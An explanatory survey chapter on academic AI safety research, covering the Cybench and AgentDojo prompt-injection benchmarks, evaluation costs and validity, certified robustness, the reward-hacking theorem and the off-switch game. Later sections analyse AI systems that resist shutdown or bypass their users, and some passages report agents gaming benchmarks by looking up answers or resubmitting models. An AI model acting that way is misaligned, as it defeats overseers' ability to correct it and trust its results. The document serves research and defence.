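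*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zürich and the company Invariant Labs, is a benchmark for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The benchmark simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank.

Writing the tasks took both teams considerable labour. The Stanford group did not have to invent its challenges, but it had to get the servers running and break each challenge down into smaller questions, so that a model could earn partial credit. At least 20 of the 27 authors worked on individual tasks, most of them on two to four each. The Zürich group designed 97 user tasks (such as paying a bill) and 27 attacker goals (such as sending money to a stranger). It then paired every task with every goal in the same environment,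 which gave

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

Validation checks that the tasks work and that their difficulty is measured in a meaningful way. Cybench takes its human comparison from the competitions, which record how long the first team took to solve each challenge, so the Stanford group did not have to pay testers. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The group also wrote a script that solves each task and reruns automatically, because old challenges often stop working. In the Oxford-led review, only about a third of benchmarks compared models with a human baseline.

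Scoring is cheap if a program can do it. Cybench gives one point for the correct flag and nothing otherwise. AgentDojo inspects the simulated environment after each run to check, for example, whether money has been transferred. It doesn't use a language model to judge the outcome, as some other benchmarks do, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Many safety properties can't be checked by a program. For instance, a human or a language model has to decide whether medical advice is harmful, and then someone has to validate the judge as well.

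The last step is to release the tasks. This lets anyone repeat the test, but the tasks also end up in the text that companies collect for training. Releasing Cybench also risked helping criminals. Zhang and colleagues released everything anyway, arguing that agents were still too weak to complete difficult attacks, that similar tools were already public, and that governments needed evidence that outsiders could check. The UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI had built comparable tests from hacking competitions but had not made them public.

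### Cybench and AgentDojo in use

When Cybench came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested, solving 17.5% of the tasks without help, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5%. No model working without help solved a task that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes. The 11-minute limit was probably more useful to policymakers than the percentages, because it compares the models with professionals.

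Others soon adopted Cybench. The US AI Safety Institute ran it on OpenAI's o1 before that model's full release, and Anthropic has reported Cybench results in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Neither had to pay Stanford for the work, which is one reason comparisons of spending can miss what universities contribute. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the tasks if it had many attempts at each, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

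Saturation of this kind changes what a dangerous-capability benchmark is useful for. In 2024, a low score on Cybench was evidence that a model could not yet do a professional hacker's work. A near-perfect score in 2026 removes that reassurance without showing how far the model's abilities extend beyond the benchmark. The benchmark can still help track when cheaper and open-weight models reach the same level.

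AgentDojo needs two scores, since an agent that is bad at completing tasks can also fail to carry out attacks. In the first tests, GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks when it wasn't attacked, and attacks on it succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Attacks on Cohere's Command R+ succeeded in only 1% of cases, but it completed just a quarter of the user tasks. The most effective defence the team tried on GPT-4o made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text. This cut successful attacks to 7.5%, but it can't help when the user's task requires the tools the attacker needs, which was true in 17% of cases.

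Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, because a defence can easily block one known attack and fail against the next. The US AI Safety Institute later wrote new attacks that succeeded far more often than the original ones. By June 2026, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark offered more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers and still found substantial differences in their behaviour. Unlike Cybench, AgentDojo can be made harder without new user tasks, which may help explain why it has lasted.

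### How many tasks are enough

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its authors could have written, so every score has a sampling error. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the score. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.5 with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

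With 40 tasks, Cybench's standard error was about 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-4o. Their scores differed by only 5 points, or two tasks. Comparing them task by task would be somewhat more precise, since both attempted the same challenges, but a two-task difference is still too small to rank them. The pattern across difficulty levels is much better evidence, because every model failed every task above the 11-minute limit.

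Combining user tasks with attacker goals to make more test cases, as AgentDojo does, reduces the margin of error less than the standard formula implies. For GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues reported a margin of ±3.9 points on the rate of successful attacks, which is 1.96 standard errors for 629 independent cases. But the cases share 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, so their results may be correlated. For example, an agent that handles one user task carelessly may do so whatever the attacker wants. The problem is clearer in the scores without an attack, where the reported margin of ±3.6 points fits a sample of 629 although there were only 97 different tasks. With n = 97, the formula gives ±9.2 points.

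These are fairly minor faults by the standards of the field. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, even though applying the formula requires no extra resources. Adding tasks, however, takes expert time and makes every run of the benchmark more expensive.

### The cost of a run

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 tasks, that a group runs each one three times, and that an agent writes 200,000 tokens per run at a price of $20 per million. The cost for one model is

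500 × 3 × 200,000 = 300 million tokens, and 300 × $20 = $6,000.

Testing ten models would cost $60,000, not far below the price of a machine with four A100s. The three runs even out the randomness in a model's answers, but they don't replace new tasks. To halve the sampling error, the group would need 2,000 tasks and $24,000 per model. These figures exclude the cost of text that the agent reads.

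Model prices vary so much that the choice of model can determine whether a study is affordable. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, 300 million output tokens would cost $22,500 with Opus 4.1 and $120 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The best public record of real costs is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), in which a Princeton-led team tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, science, web navigation and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. Evaluating one model cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, which requires agents to use live websites. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because it expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000.

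Much of this spending does little to improve accuracy. On the same web benchmark, two combinations of model and supporting software cost $171 and $1,577 but differed in accuracy by two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer did not improve its score. A group that tries cheap configurations first can therefore save a lot of money, provided it reports which configuration it used.

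Staff time adds to these costs. Before the Princeton team standardised the process, setting up a benchmark could take one person a week, and running it one task at a time could take several more weeks. The team wrote software that spreads the work over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours, and released it publicly so that other universities do not have to repeat the engineering. The team had several funders and free credits from OpenAI for the runs.

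Testing models at a given level of performance is getting cheaper, but testing the best available models is getting more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined historical token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The best models became more expensive to run because newer models are larger and write far more text before they answer. For example, if the price per token falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost is ten times higher.

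The estimates are rough. For programming, the confidence interval on the price decline includes no decline, and only a few models held the record on any of the benchmarks. The trend is still bad for safety research, because a test for a dangerous ability matters most on the newest models. A group that can wait a year might pay $600 to $1,200 for performance that cost $6,000 a year earlier, but by then companies will have released something more capable. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that evaluation costs are pushing out independent academic testers and that private firms, which publish only some of their data, are taking over the work.

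### Safety scores and general capability

Even a precise and affordable benchmark can measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether models score well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability. Like Ruan and colleagues, they used principal component analysis, but kept only the first component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as a measure of each model's capability. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

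| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
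| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. A company can train a larger model and present its higher score on such a benchmark as progress in safety, which they call "safetywashing", and an academic can do the same in a grant application.

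One reply is that a property can matter even if it improves with capability, because people are better off with models that do not repeat misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues would not deny this, but their question is where researchers should spend their effort. If ordinary development will fix a problem, a university with four GPUs should probably work on something else, such as sycophancy, which got worse as the models improved.

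Another reply is that researchers can hold the model constant. If two training methods start from the same model and one leads to a much better TruthfulQA score, differences in size or training compute cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that people will follow the rule once a benchmark becomes popular. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although its creators had included that part only as a check on ordinary question answering. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between companies' models, but a weaker objection to careful experiments on a single model, which are what most university groups can afford.

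The correlations also depend on the models in the sample, which ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. Larger models will do better across that range on almost any test that requires understanding the question. The same safety benchmark could still reveal real differences among frontier models of similar ability. A low correlation also does not prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

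Their main recommendation is that authors report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. A group with a small budget can do this by running the benchmark on a few dozen open-weight models and looking up the models' published capability scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) extends the idea with statistical models from the social sciences. If several benchmarks measure the same property, their scores should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other properties. If a set of honesty benchmarks fails this check, there is no good reason to think they measure honesty.

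Bean and colleagues raise the wider question of construct validity, meaning how well a benchmark's score supports claims about the property it is named after. Just over half of the benchmarks they reviewed offered any evidence of it. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and many reused whatever data was available. They give the example of an exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it will not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

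The review stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two experts judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. The review can't show that universities build worse benchmarks than companies do. Most of its remedies cost little, such as stating a definition, choosing tasks systematically, and examining what kinds of mistakes lower the score. A small set of well-chosen tasks can be more valid than a large set chosen for convenience, and it costs less to run.

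### How benchmarks wear out

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023, is more realistic than most benchmarks. It gives a model a real problem report from a public software project and the project's code, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. The best model in the original study solved 1.96% of the problems. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human programmers had checked, and companies began to quote their scores when they launched models.

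By early 2026, the best models solved about 80% of the Verified problems. On 23 February, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer considered the score a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these (about 82), the tests rejected correct solutions. A model that scores 80% leaves only 100 problems unsolved, so faulty tests could account for most of its failures. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

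SWE-bench Verified suffered from saturation and contamination at the same time. Contamination is more misleading because it can make a benchmark look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that a Claude 3 model beat the median human score in the 2022 final of a student hacking competition but earned no points in the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended.

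Agents with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers online even if they did not see them in training. The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used a language model to search its agents' logs and found eight cases in which an agent had done this. It also found that the supporting software for another benchmark contained some of the test examples. The team had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

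Benchmark builders can slow these processes. Bean and colleagues advise them to keep some tasks secret and to put a distinctive string in the public files, so that developers can filter those files out of training data and others can check whether they did. However, outsiders can't inspect secret tasks for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Fresh tasks are a stronger protection. Nearly half of Cybench's challenges dated from after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of the tested models ended.

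Replacing benchmark tasks that are no longer useful takes as much expert time as writing the originals, but earns a university group less credit because conferences favour new benchmarks over repairs to old ones. Debenedetti and colleagues promised to fix errors in AgentDojo and update it as models improve, but no institution had specifically funded even its first version.

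## Robustness guarantees and alignment theory

If its assumptions hold, a theorem is as true of next year's models as of this year's, whereas benchmarks go out of date. A university therefore doesn't have to repeat the work at a scale it can't afford, as it would with most findings from small models. Proofs take mathematical skill and time, which universities have, and hardly any hardware. In some robustness research, researchers prove that a defence will hold, then build and test it on a model small enough for a few desktop GPUs. With or without such tests, the main question is whether real systems satisfy the proof's assumptions.

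### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), from Carnegie Mellon University, instead proves a guarantee that covers every change up to a certain size, including those nobody has thought of yet.

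Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a vote. The software makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs f on all of them. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, with pixel values scaled from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). A small change to x barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so a class that wins the vote by a wide margin should still win.

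The theorem makes this exact. Suppose that the winning class gets at least a share pA of the votes and every other class at most pB. Then no alteration smaller than the certified radius R can change the result, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

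The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. An alteration of size 1 could change one pixel from darkest to brightest, or each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 steps between those extremes.

To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. With two classes, that classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the alteration. Even for this classifier, the winning class keeps its majority as long as the alteration is smaller than R. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of how f works or how large it is. Others had already proved weaker guarantees for the same method, but this one is the best possible, because the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

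Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained f on noisy images because a classifier that has seen only clean ones tends to fail on noisy copies. Training took about three days on four desktop GPUs, roughly what a typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use. The table gives the best result for each size of alteration.

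| Size of alteration | Correct, with a guarantee | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, and smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on ImageNet. Protecting against larger alterations requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise and lowers accuracy even when nobody is attacking.

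Most of the compute is used after training, because nobody can calculate a neural network's vote shares exactly and the software has to estimate them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image. At that speed, the 500 images they certified from the 50,000-image validation set would take about 15 hours, and the full set would take 64 days. An answer without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

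More sampling also has diminishing returns. Even if all n copies get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this limits R to about 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about 55%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) later replaced most of the sampling with a direct calculation on the classifier's output probabilities. This cut the computation for certifying each image almost tenfold and removed the need to train on noisy images. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

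### From images to language models

The image guarantee does not carry over directly to text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token cannot be changed slightly. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) concludes that certification needs new methods for discrete tokens and text generated one token at a time. Researchers can randomly mask words instead of adding noise, as in some earlier work that *CluCERT* (2025) describes. The guarantee then covers changes to up to a certain number of words.

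Such a guarantee is less useful than it sounds, because the number of changed words poorly measures how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete paraphrase may leave its meaning the same. For images, it is reasonable to define changes that should not matter as small ones. Nobody has an equally good definition for text, and someone who wants a harmful answer can phrase the request in any way.

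The vote is also harder to count with a language model, which may write a different answer to every noisy copy of a prompt, while an image classifier picks one of 1,000 labels. Researchers can sort the answers into refusals and non-refusals, but the certificate is then only as reliable as the sorting. If each of 100,000 answers were 200 tokens long and a million tokens cost $20, certifying one prompt would cost $400.

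Certified robustness for language models was still at an early stage in 2025 and 2026. *CluCERT* describes the use of smoothing in text as limited and two existing methods as slow because they call a large model repeatedly. Its method filters the prompt to keep the core meaning, then certifies the filtered version. This is a sensible way to ignore irrelevant words, but the guarantee depends on the filter preserving that meaning. Standardised tests such as AgentDojo are more developed, but a good score shows only that a model withstood the attacks in the test, which is the kind of evidence that Cohen and colleagues wanted to improve on.

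Smoothing may be more useful for parts of a system that make simple choices. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies ideas from smoothing to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Choosing the better of two answers is binary classification, so a certified radius makes sense again. The aim is to stop training from exploiting errors in the reward model, a problem that academics have also studied with pure theory.

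### The reward-hacking theorem

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they use a proxy, a simpler reward that they hope will lead to the behaviour they want. In a well-known failure, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this problem. Its four authors worked at Oxford, Cambridge and Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

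A policy π is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that a system following π can expect. A proxy is hackable if the system has two policies available, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

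Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) has a higher proxy reward but a lower true value than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. None of the eight possible combinations of rooms then has a higher proxy reward and a lower true value than another.

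That changes once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. The proxy that seemed safe is therefore hackable, because the second policy earns more proxy reward but is worse for the owner.

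The theorem applies when a system can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random) and the true reward does not give all policies the same value. Under these conditions, a proxy is hackable unless it gives all policies the same value or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The second exception is of little practical help, since a designer with such a proxy would already have specified the task perfectly.

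The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a sum. Each policy determines how often the system takes each action in each situation, with later actions usually counting for less, and J is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by their rewards. Each reward function therefore has one direction in the space of frequencies along which J rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some third direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The system can always move a little way in that direction because probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The same argument works if the system considers only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

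Skalse and colleagues also proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the system has only a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from Edinburgh and Stanford, slightly corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. The condition matters, for example, when the system makes a single choice between two actions. Each policy is then one number, the probability of the first action, and any reward that is higher for one action than the other rises or falls steadily with that number. A proxy must therefore rank the policies exactly as the true reward does or in exactly the opposite order.

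The usual criticism of the definition is that it is too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this objection and proposes an alternative based on proxies that correlate with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues largely agree with the criticism. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the only mismatch is some behaviour that the proxy undervalues, such as solving climate change, which a robot is unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also does not have to lead to hacking. In earlier experiments they cite, training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

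One way to keep the definition is to apply it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two, the policy that the corrected proxy favours and a reference policy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable for that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether training on the proxy made the system worse than it was before.

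The theorem is best read as a warning against treating any reward as a complete description of what people want. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a system in a controlled setting, then testing the system itself before deployment. In Chen and colleagues' study, some AI agents raised their scores by resubmitting the same model, which is a small example of why such testing is needed.

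### The off-switch game

If a proxy turns out to be wrong, people can still switch the system off if it lets them. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. The work came from the University of California, Berkeley, with public and philanthropic grants, and consists of algebra and a few plots.

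The game has two players, a human and a robot whose only goal is to benefit the human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a range of possible values and their probabilities. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it act or switch it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

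| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the robot act only if U is not negative. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which compares the expected payoff from waiting with that of the better alternative. Suppose that the robot assigns a 70% probability to U = 10 and a 30% probability to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human will prevent the harmful action. Δ is thus 3, and the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

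The incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty. If it were certain that U = 10, waiting and acting would both be worth 10, and even a slight chance of the human pressing the switch by mistake would make acting better. When the robot is uncertain, waiting can be better even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting in the example above is worth 7 − 10q, which is more than 4 as long as q is below 30%. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, q would have to be below 5%. In this example, the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess.

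Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula for a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[s] − |μ| × P(C).

Here s measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty and better human judgment both increase Δ. But deference is not always desirable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch.

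Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with almost no information about what people want will seldom propose anything useful. In the paper's simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excessive uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game and replies

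Many objections to the off-switch game concern its assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and human error unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is imperfectly rational, but it is not sufficient, since a robot that expects enough bad decisions does better to ignore them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related result by Milli and colleagues, in which a robot that infers what a fallible person wants can serve that person better than one that obeys every instruction.

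A more serious objection is that the robot's own reasoning may be faulty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a game in which an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The action therefore either gains 2 or loses 50, while a safe alternative always gains 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead and values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1. The human's instructions may help the robot learn θ, but whatever θ is, it will take the action and ignore an order to shut down. Since θ is 1 in half of these cases, the human loses 50 in 5% of all cases. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the remaining cases can add.

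Carey proposes hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown order, which raises the best achievable result to 0.9. This fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works, but one small piece of code is easier to verify than everything a machine has learned about human preferences. The proposal seems like sound engineering, because people need an off-switch most when something else has gone wrong, whereas the original game assumes that the machine's uncertainty is accurate.

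The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

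| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a rational user allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only with the other kind, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore has a good reason to bypass a perfectly rational user. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. In some games, however, giving the human more information, but not all of it, makes the AI defer less.

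The result shows that serving people's interests and always accepting shutdown are different goals, and a designer may have to choose between them. It does not show that such an AI would be harmful, because the user in this example benefits from the assistant's independence. An outsider would struggle to tell an AI that bypasses people for their own good from one that does so because of the kind of error Carey describes.

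One response is to make safety a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and proves that a small set of additional objectives is enough to make the AI accept correction. These objectives are defined in terms of whether the off-switch still works, whether the AI is truthful and whether its actions are reversible. This approach handles private information better than programming errors, since someone still has to implement the objectives correctly. Another response, which *The Veto Variable* attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, is that rewarding deference during training could make it a stable habit, whatever the machine calculates about its uncertainty. Universities could test that claim on small models, but this would produce an experimental finding, not a proof.

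### What developers have taken up

Other researchers have used all three ideas extensively, but there is little public evidence that frontier developers have built them into their products. A company that smoothed its language model would have to generate thousands of answers to certify one, and the certificate would not cover a reworded request. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, large language models do not choose their actions by calculating with an explicit probability distribution over human preferences. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, worked at OpenAI as well as Berkeley, so at least one developer had early access to the idea.

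The reward-hacking theorem is closer to what companies do. They commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward model learned from people's judgments as the proxy. Developers often limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which fits Skalse and colleagues' advice to restrict either the available policies or the optimisation. The theorem explains why this precaution is sensible, but developers were already taking it before the theorem was published.

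Academic groups have also exposed weaknesses in models' safety training. A company can act on such a finding more easily than on a theorem, because the finding concerns a particular product and the company can test a fix. Benchmarks such as Cybench have spread because developers can run them on a finished model, whereas certified robustness or built-in uncertainty would require them to change how they build or run the model.

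## Interpretability on open-weight models

Interpretability researchers, like people who run benchmarks, can work on a finished model, but they also need access to its internal activations, which a typical API does not provide. University groups therefore rely on open-weight models. Many of their experiments need little compute because they only run the model and read or change those activations.

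A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token. Each layer adds its results to the vector, which carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Most layers have two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

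### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activation vectors contain a certain piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers run the model on labelled examples and save the vector x at one layer, usually for the last token. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

fits the labels as well as possible, and measure the probe's accuracy on new examples. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the model the information appears.

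For Llama-3.3-70B, such a probe has only 8,193 numbers to fit, which a laptop can do in seconds. Nearly all the compute goes into running the model, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For 10,000 examples of 100 tokens, that makes

10,000 × 100 × 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or less than eight minutes on two A100s at half their peak speed. Measured times are similarly short. In tests of *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for this kind of experiment, evaluating three lie-detection probes on 371 examples took about two minutes, using two H100s for a 27-billion-parameter model and four for one with 120 billion.

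The result of probing depends heavily on the labels, as two studies of the board game Othello showed. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves without showing it a board, then used probes to recover which squares were black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about roughly one square in five, while more complicated probes made few errors. Nanda and colleagues later relabelled the black and white squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly.

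Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts with different answers and ideally the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Space Needle is in the city of". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activation vectors. They then run it on the second prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and one token with the saved vector from the first run. If that vector carries information about the city, the model should now assign a higher probability to Paris.

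Let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Seattle". The effect of the swap is

(D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second).

A value of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means this single vector was enough to produce the first answer in full. Repeating the test for every layer and token shows where the information travels.

Each patching test takes one run of the model. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) report that a patching run on 32 examples with Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second on a machine with four H100s. At that speed, the 480 tests needed to cover all 32 layers at 15 token positions would take less than three minutes.

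### How GPT-2 XL recalls facts

The best-known academic result from this technique concerns factual recall. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues, mainly at MIT and Northeastern University, studied GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 3 GB, so it runs on almost any desktop GPU.

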